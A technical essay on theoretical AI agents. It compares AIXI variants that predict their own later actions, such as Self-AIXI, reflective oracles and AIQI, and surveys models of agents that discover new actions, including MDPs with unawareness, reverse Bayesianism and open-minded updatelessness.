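where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the expected future reward if the agent takes $a$ now and $\zeta$ chooses every later action. The maximum applies only to the present step.

Planning one step at a time can still lead to good long-term behaviour. At first, $\zeta$ predicts mediocre actions. The agent picks the action that would be best if its later actions followed these predictions, and this action is usually better than the one $\zeta$ predicted. As better actions accumulate in the history, $\zeta$ shifts towards policies that choose well, and the estimated values rise. Catt and colleagues intended this as a theory of programs such as MuZero, which train a network to imitate the results of their own search. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally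 well in the other two.

Suppose the cleaning robot runs Self-AIXI and its record contains the actions carried out. After enough visits, $\zeta$ predicts that it will clean half the time in the contaminated room and spill the other half. Entering is then worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=0.5$$

and the robot stays in the corridor. It has learned that something alters its later choices, which joint AIXI could predict but not use.

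The agent updates its policy weights only when it acts, and its environment weights only when it receives a percept. Watching another robot spill waste would therefore not change the policy weights. The watching robot might still expect to malfunction if a policy that already has a high weight predicts that it will spill waste after seeing another robot do so.

The proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI has two gaps. It requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be one of the policies in $\zeta$, but Catt and colleagues gave no class of policies for which this is true. It also requires a condition they call "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly the agent may do after actions it would not normally take. Wyeth objects that a condition of this kind essentially assumes the conclusion.

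### Oracles for self-prediction

An agent that predicts its own actions needs hypotheses powerful enough to describe itself. If its hypothesis class lacks its own policy, adding that policy does not work, because the larger class changes the mixture, which changes the agent's choices, and the resulting policy may again be missing. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano provided the main tool for solving this problem in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer cannot. A reflective oracle takes a machine and a number $p$, and answers whether the machine outputs 1 with probability above $p$. The machine may consult the same oracle.

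A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction that self-prediction seems to invite, because it may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Neither fixed answer would be correct. If the oracle tosses a fair coin instead, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

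The oracle also removes the wasted probability that caused joint AIXI's errors. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle assigns 1 some fixed probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and assigns the rest to 0.

Reflective AIXI uses a universal mixture over environments that can consult such an oracle. A machine with the same oracle can compute the agent's choices, so the agent's own program can appear in its hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the class. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable: a program can approximate their answers with guesses that eventually settle, although one never knows when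 they have. Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to close the first gap in the proof about Self-AIXI, by giving a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy.

Reflective AIXI has a wider hypothesis class than AIXI, so it can consider some additional successor hypotheses, such as a world in which another agent of its own kind takes over its output. But it still maximises over all its own future actions, so it still overvalues the contaminated room.

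A drawback of reflective oracles is that there are many of them, none is the standard choice, and different oracles can lead to different agents. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that several players share the same oracle, but they consider the assumption more sensible for a single agent modelling itself.

### Learning a rule whatever the actions are

The oracle also solves the prediction problem in the echo environment. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies rules that cover only part of a sequence, such as "every second bit repeats the one before". The proof compares the reflective predictor $\xi^O$ with a hypothesis $\nu$ that follows the rule where it applies and copies the probabilities of $\xi^O$ everywhere else. In the echo environment, $\nu$ gives each action the same probability as $\xi^O$ does, and gives each correct echo probability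 1.

This hypothesis belongs to the class because the oracle allows a machine to compute the predictor's probabilities to any accuracy. It therefore has a weight of at least $2^{-c}$, where $c$ depends on the length of the rule, and $\xi^O$ gives every history at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. The action probabilities are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

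$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\xi^O(e_t\mid h_{<t}\,a_t)\;\ge\;2^{-c}$$

for every sequence of actions. The predictor can give the correct echo a probability of 1/2 or less at most $c$ times, even if an adversary picks the actions. The same argument fails for Solomonoff's original prior, because a hypothesis that copies its uncomputable predictions may lie outside the class.

Kusum's theorem also covers rules that involve chance. If a computable rule sets lower and upper limits on the probability of the next bit, the predictor's probabilities approach the permitted range almost surely. This gives the reflective predictor the kind of guarantee that Wyeth and Hutter doubted for the normalised one. The guarantee covers only prediction, so the quality of the agent's choices still depends on how it plans.

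### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines the reflective predictor with one-step planning in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it predicts both actions and percepts with a single mixture. It chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, using the same mixture to predict everything that follows, including its own later actions.

Like Self-AIXI, this agent can learn to stay out of the contaminated room. Wyeth argues that the agent's estimated values approach the true ones if an oracle machine can compute the environment, the policy and the corruption, and if the corruption leaves every action at least some fixed probability.

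Self-reflective AIXI does not correct every kind of corruption. Suppose a wiring fault always swaps the red and blue levers, and the agent's record shows the lever that actually moved. Hardened AIXI would learn to select red to get blue. Self-reflective AIXI would keep selecting blue and getting red, because reward has followed blue whenever blue appears in its record. Wyeth finds this acceptable, since a decision theory is supposed to determine which action the agent wants, assuming it has control.

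Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, the single mixture's probabilities agree up to a constant factor with those of an agent that keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, as Self-AIXI does. Each agent has hypotheses that approximate how the other models itself, and the two differ mainly in which self-model they initially favour.

### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later actions may fail to trust itself. In an example that Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Let the other island be worth 1, staying ashore 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent predicts that it will swim with probability $q$, jumping is worth

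$$q\cdot1+(1-q)\cdot0=q$$

For $q=0.4$ the agent stays ashore. It never observes what it would do in the water, so its prediction may never improve. If it were in the water, it would swim, since swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. AIXI values jumping at $\max(1,0)=1$, so it jumps.

This differs from the traps that stop AIXI from exploring, because here the agent is wrong only about itself and may know everything about the environment. Requiring the agent not to assume it will act well later keeps the cleaning robot out of the contaminated room, and it also keeps the swimmer ashore.

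Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves the problem. According to the theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment does almost as well as possible if it gives probability at least $1-\delta$, for small enough $\delta$, to the hypothesis that self-reflective AIXI is acting in that environment. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it would not take.

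Sink or swim illustrates the problem. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it is self-reflective AIXI on the first island, and that self-reflective AIXI stays ashore. This hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 0, so when the agent considers what would follow a jump, Bayes' rule removes the hypothesis and leaves only the other 0.1% of the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs give sinking a probability of 0.6, jumping is worth 0.4. The agent stays ashore, as it predicted, and gets 0.5 instead of 1. Reducing the remainder to one in a million changes nothing, because the calculation uses only the proportions within it. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special "cooperative" oracle might repair it.

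### Exploration and predicted returns

Kim and Lee add random exploration to Self-AIXI, which gives the agent evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid. If the swimmer has two actions and picks one at random with probability 0.1, it jumps by accident with probability 0.05 per step. Once in the water it chooses to swim, but the same exploration makes it sink with probability 0.05. As with other traps, an agent that has drowned still satisfies the optimality guarantee.

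AIQI, Kim and Lee's own agent, predicts only its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ steps. A return is not known until all its rewards have arrived, so AIQI inserts past returns into its history only at intervals of at least $H$ steps. It then predicts the return for each possible action and picks the action with the highest expected return.

Kim and Lee do not discuss corrupted actions, but the returns AIQI records would reflect their effects. If the robot malfunctions in half of its visits to the contaminated room, the returns after entering are correspondingly low. AIQI can thus learn to avoid places where something alters its later choices, without modeling the cause.

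Kim and Lee prove that AIQI may also fail to learn good behaviour when another policy produces the history. AIQI then estimates what each action is worth if that policy, rather than AIQI, chooses the later actions. For example, if the history shows a swimmer who always jumped in and sank, AIQI would stay ashore even though it could jump in and choose to swim.

### How far ahead to trust oneself

Genewein and colleagues credit a newer framework, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, with letting an AIXI-like agent consider itself and similar agents as parts of the world. The framework replaces environments with "universes", each of which gives probabilities to both actions and percepts. The agent's mixture $\rho$ over universes has two parts, a self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$ and an environment model $\rho(e\mid h\,a)$. The agent updates the same weights after each action and each percept,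 so a robot that sees another robot malfunction can directly give more weight to universes in which it malfunctions too.

The framework includes several ways to plan. An "embedded best response" is the policy that does best in the environment model, and it ignores the self-model. A one-step planner uses the self-model for every action after the present one. A $k$-step planner is in between. It chooses the best action for $k$ steps and leaves the rest to the self-model:

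$$Q^k(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}(h\,a\,e,a')\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward in the next percept $e$. For $k=1$, the value under $\rho$'s own predictions takes the place of the maximum.

The two examples illustrate the choice of $k$. The table ignores discounting and assumes that the robot has learned how often it spills, while the swimmer assigns a probability of 0.4 to swimming.

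| Planner | Contaminated room (corridor: 0.6) | Jumping (staying ashore: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.5, stays out | 0.4, stays ashore |
| Two or more steps | 1, goes in | 1, jumps |
| True value | 0.5 | 1 |

A two-step planner assumes that it will control its next action as well as the present one. This assumption is correct for the swimmer but wrong for the robot, so neither the one-step planner nor the two-step planner gets both cases right. The self-model could help the one-step planner if the swimmer had evidence about how it behaves in water, but the swimmer can only get that evidence by jumping in.

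The mixture's predictions converge to the truth along the path the agent actually takes if the mixture gives enough weight to the true universe, which contains the agent. The framework meets this condition with either reflective oracles or a new construction, the "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use. Under further assumptions, a $k$-step planner comes to act like one that plans without limit. Its self-model learns to imitate planning $k$ steps ahead, so planning another $k$ steps with that self-model is equivalent to planning $2k$ steps ahead, and so on.

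### The action alphabets of these agents

None of these agents can add a symbol to its action alphabet.

| Agent | Action alphabet | Can it learn that something may alter its later choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Fixed and finite | Its model can, but its planning ignores this |
| Hardened AIXI | The same as AIXI's | Yes, as a feature of the environment |
| Self-AIXI | Fixed and finite | Yes, from the record of its actions |
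| Reflective AIXI | Fixed and finite | Its planning assumes control of all later choices |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Fixed and finite | Yes, from its actions and percepts |
| Embedded universal agent | Fixed and finite | Yes, but only planners that use the self-model act on it |
| AIQI | Fixed and finite | Indirectly, through lower returns |

Wyeth and Hutter enlarge the smaller of the two alphabets so that actions and percepts use the same symbols, but they do this before the interaction starts, so the agent gains no new actions during it. Wyeth and colleagues describe players who are at first "not even aware" that they have opponents. These players already have hypotheses in which the environment behaves as opponents would, so in the terms used here they are uncertain rather than unaware.

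Predicting actions makes the exclusion of unlisted ones more explicit. Self-AIXI's predictions for the machine with three levers, only two of which it can pull, satisfy

$$\zeta(\text{red}\mid h)+\zeta(\text{blue}\mid h)=1$$

after every history, which leaves nothing for green. If an agent's predictor is a semimeasure, the sum may be lower, but the missing probability stands for the sequence ending and not for an unknown action.

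A more radical proposal replaces the record of selected actions with the agent's view of its own movements. The agent would predict what follows each view and choose the one with the best consequences. A camera can show an arm pulling the green lever even if no motor command produces that movement, so the agent could represent and value an option that its designers left out. But it would still need a way to turn the chosen view into a movement, and this machine's wiring carries only the commands for red and blue.

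## How do theories of growing awareness bring in a new action?

None of these AIXI variants can add to its own list of actions, but people often do, and computer scientists and economists have built models of this. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use an example from 1920s Australia, where a moth eradicated an invasive cactus called the prickly pear. They describe a conservationist who compares releasing the moth with uprooting the cactus by hand, but doesn't consider a targeted chemical or a different biological control. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people like her can learn to predict that they will think of more possibilities, though not which ones.

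### The explore action

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states and a set of actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Unlike in AIXI's environments, the earlier history makes no difference. In their version, the MDP with unawareness, the agent starts out knowing only some of the actions. The model has these parts:

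- $A$ is the true set of actions, and $g_A(s)$ contains those that the agent could perform in state $s$.
- $g_0(s)$ contains the actions in $g_A(s)$ that the agent knows about at the start.
- $a_0$ is a special "explore" action. It is available in every state, leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action.
- $D(j,t)$ is the probability that the $t$-th attempt to explore in a state succeeds, if $j$ actions remain undiscovered there and all earlier attempts have failed.
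- $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the rewards for exploring with and without success.

The agent can perform only the actions it knows. When it discovers a new action, it learns the action's effects by trying it, as it does with its other actions.

The model is meant for an agent that suspects it is missing something. An agent without this suspicion would act as if the actions it is unaware of did not exist. Halpern and colleagues also consider unknown states a minor problem, because an agent that reaches a new state can try its known actions there. More recent work still concentrates on states. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give each newly found state the average value of the known states and keep the action set fixed.

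Exploring means searching a much larger space of potential actions. In a video game, this space might contain every combination of mouse movements, key presses and eye movements in front of the webcam, and for a mathematician trying to prove a theorem, it might contain every English text. Halpern and colleagues do not model this space and instead use $D$ to summarise the search. When someone looks for the power button on a new phone, $D$ rises with each failure because less of the surface remains. $D$ falls during the search for a proof, since each failure makes it less likely that a proof exists. Random tests in a fixed space give a constant $D$.

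### How often must exploration succeed?

Suppose one action remains undiscovered in some state. The probability that $T$ attempts all fail is

$$F(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-D(1,t)\bigr)\;\le\;e^{-\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(1,t)}$$

because $1-x\le e^{-x}$. If the sum of the discovery probabilities grows without limit, $F(T)$ goes to 0 and the agent is sure to find the action eventually. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, $F(T)$ never falls below some positive number. Halpern and colleagues prove that, apart from some technical conditions, this also decides whether an agent can learn to behave near-optimally. It can if $\sum_t D(1,t)=\infty$, and it cannot if the sum is finite.

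For example, suppose the agent at the machine with three levers knows about the red and blue levers, and exploring sometimes gives it a working command for the green one. The table shows the probability that it has not yet found this command.

| Attempts | $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)^2$ | $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)$ | $D(1,t)=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
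| 999 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

With $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)^2$, the discovery probabilities add up to only about 0.64, and the probability of failure after $T$ attempts is $(T+2)/(2(T+1))$. The agent's chance of finding the green lever therefore stays below 1/2 however many attempts it makes, and its long-run expected reward is at most halfway between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 per pull. With $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)$, the probability of failure is $1/(T+1)$, which goes to 0 as $T$ grows.

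Halpern and colleagues use the faster-falling rate to show how little other knowledge helps. Their agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it brings, but not what the action is. They compare the agent to someone who knows what a proof that P ≠ NP would be worth.

Their learning algorithm, URMAX, explores in each state until the discovery probabilities there add up to at least $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the designers accept. With one state and $\delta=0.05$, the required sum is $\ln 80\approx4.38$. Reaching it takes 121 attempts if $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)$ and 439 if $D(1,t)=0.01$. If the sum after $T$ attempts were only $\ln(\ln T+1)$, it would take about $2\times10^{34}$ attempts. In general, near-optimal behaviour is learnable in polynomial time if the sum grows at least in proportion to $\ln T$,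 while growth of only $\ln(\ln T+1)$ leads to exponential time.

URMAX does not require the number of states, the number of actions or the largest reward as inputs. It starts with low estimates of all three and raises them. It does require $D$, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that $D$ is.

### A robot learns to walk

Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2016), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, tested URMAX on a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot had to travel 5 metres from the centre of an arena to its edge, using any gait that kept it upright. Each action was a sequence of up to four postures lasting about half a second. They varied six leg joints, so two settings per joint give $(2^6)^4$, or about 17 million, sequences of four postures, and three settings give about 282 billion. Most of these sequences make the robot fall over.

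| Search method | Possible actions | Useful actions found in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force, two settings per joint | 17 million | 131 |
| Brute force, three settings per joint | 282 billion | 89 |
| Hints from a human expert | 6.6 trillion | 180 |

The expert supplied a rough order of joint movements, a way to stand up, and the tip that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also suggested ten settings for each ankle, which is why there are more possible actions.

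The robot found more than 15 stable gaits, and in the best one it walks backwards. Rong and colleagues give the top speed as 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the record for this type of robot. A program that tried random sequences of actions found no stable gait in 24 hours. Another program, which repeated single useful actions, found one stable gait, with a speed of 0.0058 metres per second. Bad hints made the robot do worse than brute force. Each method had only one trial, so the differences between them may be partly luck.

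Rong and colleagues call the robot unaware of an action until it has identified the action as potentially useful. But the robot's program could produce every sequence of postures from the start, just as an agent with a small alphabet of actions can spell out long codes. The robot discovered previously unknown effects of some of these sequences, but it gained no new joint or motor command.

### Learning actions from an expert

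Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, replace random discovery with advice from an expert who knows the whole problem. Their agent starts with some of the actions and some of the variables that describe the state. The expert comments only if enough time has passed since the last comment, a better action was available, and the agent either has recent losses above a tolerance $\beta$ or is taking too long to finish. The expert then tells the agent which action would have been better in the last step. If the action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list. The agent has no past data on what the action does, so it gives the action a new model with a default prior.

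Advice can also reveal missing variables. If the expert recommends an umbrella on one occasion and a sun hat on another, and the two occasions look the same to the agent, the agent asks what was different and learns about rain. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to within the expert's tolerance, provided every variable matters for some decision.

In tests on two standard problems, the agent learned near-optimal behaviour. In the first, a robot fetches coffee and should avoid getting wet. At the start, the agent knows one of the four actions and one of the six variables. The second is a factory problem, where it starts out knowing four of 14 actions and one of 14 variables. The agent learned faster when it kept its earlier knowledge after each discovery than when it started again.

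A very tolerant expert never told the coffee robot about the umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough without it. The number of actions the agent discovers therefore depends on the expert's standards, and the agent can only discover actions that the expert knows. Innes and Lascarides also assume that an agent can perform an action as soon as it learns the action's name. This would not hold for the machine with three levers, because someone would still have to connect the green lever.

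### Reverse Bayesianism

An agent that gains a new action also needs probabilities for that action's results, and may need to reconsider its old probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for the old probabilities. They build the possible states of the world from the acts and consequences a person knows about. Each state specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts and two consequences give $2^2=4$ states.

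If the person discovers a third consequence, there are $3^2=9$ states, the four old ones and five new ones. Karni and Vierø's example is syphilis, which Europeans had not known was a possible consequence of sex. If the person discovers a third act instead, there are $2^3=8$ states, because each old state splits into two according to which consequence the new act would have. Their examples include the nuclear chain reaction, a new way to produce electricity and explosions.

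In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent that rules out some states keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the others. Karni and Vierø show that, under certain axioms about preferences, the ratios between the old states' probabilities also stay the same when the set of states grows.

For example, suppose the red lever gives a reward with probability 0.4 and the blue lever with probability 0.5, independently. The agent then discovers that it can also pull a green lever.

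| Old state | Old probability | Green would pay | Green would not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue would pay | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Only red would pay | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Only blue would pay | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Neither would pay | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The two new probabilities in each row add up to the old one, so the ratios between rows are unchanged. But the rule also allows the agent to swap the last two columns, which would reduce green's chance of paying from 0.9 to 0.1. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probabilities of new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not supply a prior either. However, the probabilities of new events determine whether the agent should try a new action.

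A new consequence changes the table differently. If the agent realises that a lever might also jam, and gives the five new states a total probability of 0.1, the probabilities of the four old states fall to 0.18, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.27. Their ratios again stay the same.

### When a discovery is also evidence

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the ratios should sometimes change. The reason is that a new possibility can be relevant to a comparison between old ones. They give three counterexamples:

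- Nineteenth-century physicists had considered whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, but had not thought of special relativity. Learning of the theory changed how likely they found each answer.
- You see your partner enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely, compared with their being warm friends.
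- You expect a film at your local cinema to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Then you realise that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner prefers simple things, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely than before.

When someone discovers an act, the old states split, just as each old possibility in the cinema example splits into an easy version and a difficult one. In a lever version of the example, the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the blue lever can jam the machine. It then discovers that it can pull a third lever, labeled "reset". Machines that never jam rarely need a reset lever, so the agent might reasonably raise this probability to 0.3. The odds change from 1:9 to 3:7, although the agent has not pulled any lever.

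Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can divide such cases into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps its ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that would explain the second one. The defence seems stronger for a physical lever, whose existence and label an agent could observe separately, than for an agent that simply thinks of a new way to use its arm.

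Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, which requires only that the old probabilities stay the same conditional on one of the old possibilities being true. If a discovery only splits the old possibilities, one of them is still certain to be true, so the weaker rule also forbids any change to the old probabilities. It therefore fails in the cinema example. They conclude that the ratio between two old probabilities should stay the same only if the discovery is irrelevant to comparing them. Discovering a new action may therefore require an agent to reconsider its old ones.

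AIXI's enlarged mixture $\xi'$ does not follow reverse Bayesianism exactly. Its probabilities can differ from the old mixture's by a factor of up to $2^c$ in either direction, so the odds between two series of percepts can change by a factor of up to $2^{2c}$. These changes come from differences in program length and need not reflect what the discovery implies about the old levers. AIXI could still learn from the "reset" label in the ordinary way if it saw the label through a camera.

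### Would an explore action help AIXI?

A designer could add the explore action to AIXI's alphabet as a symbol, $a_0$. AIXI would then have hypotheses about what follows it, such as a message that symbol 17 now pulls the green lever. If symbol 17 is already in the alphabet as a spare, AIXI can use the message, and finding the lever is ordinary learning about new equipment. If symbol 17 is not in the alphabet, AIXI can believe the message but cannot output the symbol that pulls the lever.

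The difference affects whether AIXI explores at all. Suppose that it has $n$ pulls left and earns 0.5 per pull from the blue lever. Exploring uses up one pull, pays nothing and reveals the green lever with probability $p$. With a spare symbol, exploring once has an expected total of

$$p\,(n-1)+(1-p)\cdot0.5\,(n-1)$$

which is more than the $0.5\,n$ from staying on blue if $p>1/(n-1)$. With 101 pulls left, any $p$ above 1/100 is enough. Without a spare symbol, the agent can only go back to blue, so exploring is worth $0.5\,(n-1)$ whatever $p$ is. AIXI would never explore, even if it were certain to find the lever.

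One way around this is to let the available actions depend on the history, as Halpern and colleagues let them depend on what the agent has discovered. AIXI's formula would then maximise over a set $\mathcal{A}(h)$ at each history $h$. But a designer would have to define this set for every possible history in advance, so all the sets together would again form a fixed list. Halpern and colleagues' model likewise contains the complete set $A$, although URMAX does not receive it, and the modeller must also supply $D$.

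The explore action still lets an agent reason about options it cannot describe. The agent knows that it might find something, and it needs only the chance of success and the likely reward, both of which it could estimate from experience. For instance, if three of its last hundred attempts succeeded and the new actions raised its reward by 0.2 on average, it could expect similar results from the next attempts.

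Some philosophers instead propose a "catch-all" hypothesis that something not on the list is true. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of such a hypothesis. The agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities to define the catch-all as everything it has not thought of. An explore action avoids this difficulty because the agent only has to know how to perform it.

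Even with a spare symbol, AIXI might not use the explore action if its prior is unlucky, whereas URMAX explores a fixed number of times in each state.

Surprising evidence can also make an agent aware of something new. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) describe a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people began to breed the snakes, many escaped, and the number of cobras rose. None of the governor's causal models could explain this. In the formal model, such an agent has backup beliefs for evidence to which it had given probability 0. Halpern and colleagues treat these beliefs as the analyst's description of how the agent would react, not as something the agent has in mind beforehand.

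An agent that always acts the same way may never see such evidence. In another of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each time, so the tribe never has a reason to reconsider. The model again includes the agent's available actions from the start.

### Commitments made before a discovery

An updateless agent chooses a complete policy at the beginning and follows it even if a different action later looks better. This can be an advantage when others can predict what the agent will do. But the agent considered only the possibilities it had thought of when it chose the policy, so the policy doesn't account for any it discovers later. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what the agent should do when it discovers one.

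Their example is a game of Chicken in which each driver can dare or swerve. A predictor who knows Alice's policy moves first, and Alice sees the move before she responds. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. A normal predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to dare whatever the predictor does, so always daring is her best commitment.

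A "crazy" predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is. If Alice gives this type a probability of $p$ at the start, her two main policies have the expected values

$$U(\text{always dare})=-10\,p,\qquad U(\text{swerve if the predictor dares})=-1$$

Always daring is better only if $p<1/10$.

Now suppose that Alice commits to always daring before she has thought of crazy predictors. The predictor dares, and only then does she realise that this type might exist. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery and keeps daring. If she is open-minded, she goes through these steps:

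1. She decides what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, if she had thought of them.
2. She works out which policy would have been best at the start with that probability, among those that fit what she has already done.
3. She follows that policy from now on.

If Alice decides on $p=0.2$, she swerves, because −1 is better than −2. She chooses a new prior and evaluates whole policies with it. This is not a Bayesian update, because she doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence about its type.

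Open-mindedness can leave Alice worse off. A normal predictor can foresee that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares. Alice then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent can profit by making it aware of something. They show that no rule can always avoid exploitation and also always choose the policy that, under the new prior, was best at the start.

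They also define a cautious version that revises its policy only if doing so does not make it exploitable. In the Chicken game, this version always dares, which has an expected value of −2 if $p=0.2$. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because its policy is better by Alice's own revised standards. But they leave open how an agent should choose its new prior, which determines whether Alice swerves in this game.

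In the comments on *open minded updatelessness*, one reader objected that an agent can only expect its future beliefs to match its present ones, so it doesn't need to plan for later updates. Another replied that this does not settle what Alice should do once the specific hypothesis occurs to her. She still has to judge her commitment by either her old prior or the one she should have had, and the two can lead to different choices.

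### Discovering an action after committing

Alice discovers something about her opponent. Her own actions remain daring and swerving, so her old policy and all its alternatives contain only actions she already knew. If she instead discovered a new action, her old policy would still specify what to do after every history of old actions. A closed-minded agent would therefore always have an action to take, but it would never take the new one. On the machine with three levers, it would keep pulling blue for 0.5 per pull after an engineer had connected the green lever.

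An open-minded agent has more to rebuild than in the original example. It needs a prior that includes the new action's results and a policy for every history in which that action occurs, because its old policy doesn't cover those histories.

The revised policy may still avoid the new action. Suppose Alice notices a side road only after the predictor dares, and turning into it would give her −0.2. If she is certain that the predictor is normal, always daring is still her best commitment, with a value of 0, because a predictor who knew she would turn off would dare, and she would get −0.2. An agent that considered only the present situation would turn off, because −0.2 is better than −10.

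If the predictor is crazy with probability $p$, always daring is worth $-10\,p$ and turning off is worth −0.2, so always daring is better only if $p<1/50$. The side road has lowered the threshold from 1/10. Suppose Alice has known about crazy predictors from the start and gives them a probability of 1/20. Before she notices the road, her best policy is to dare, which is worth −0.5. Afterwards, her best policy is to turn off, which improves her expected result to −0.2. But a normal predictor can still gain by daring, because that makes her notice the road and turn off, so she gets −0.2 instead of 0.

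AIXI does not face this conflict, because its environments respond to its actions and not to its policy. Under the usual discounting, the policy that is best at the start remains best later unless the list of actions changes. If an engineer changes the list, the open-minded response is to plan again with $\xi'$ and the old history.
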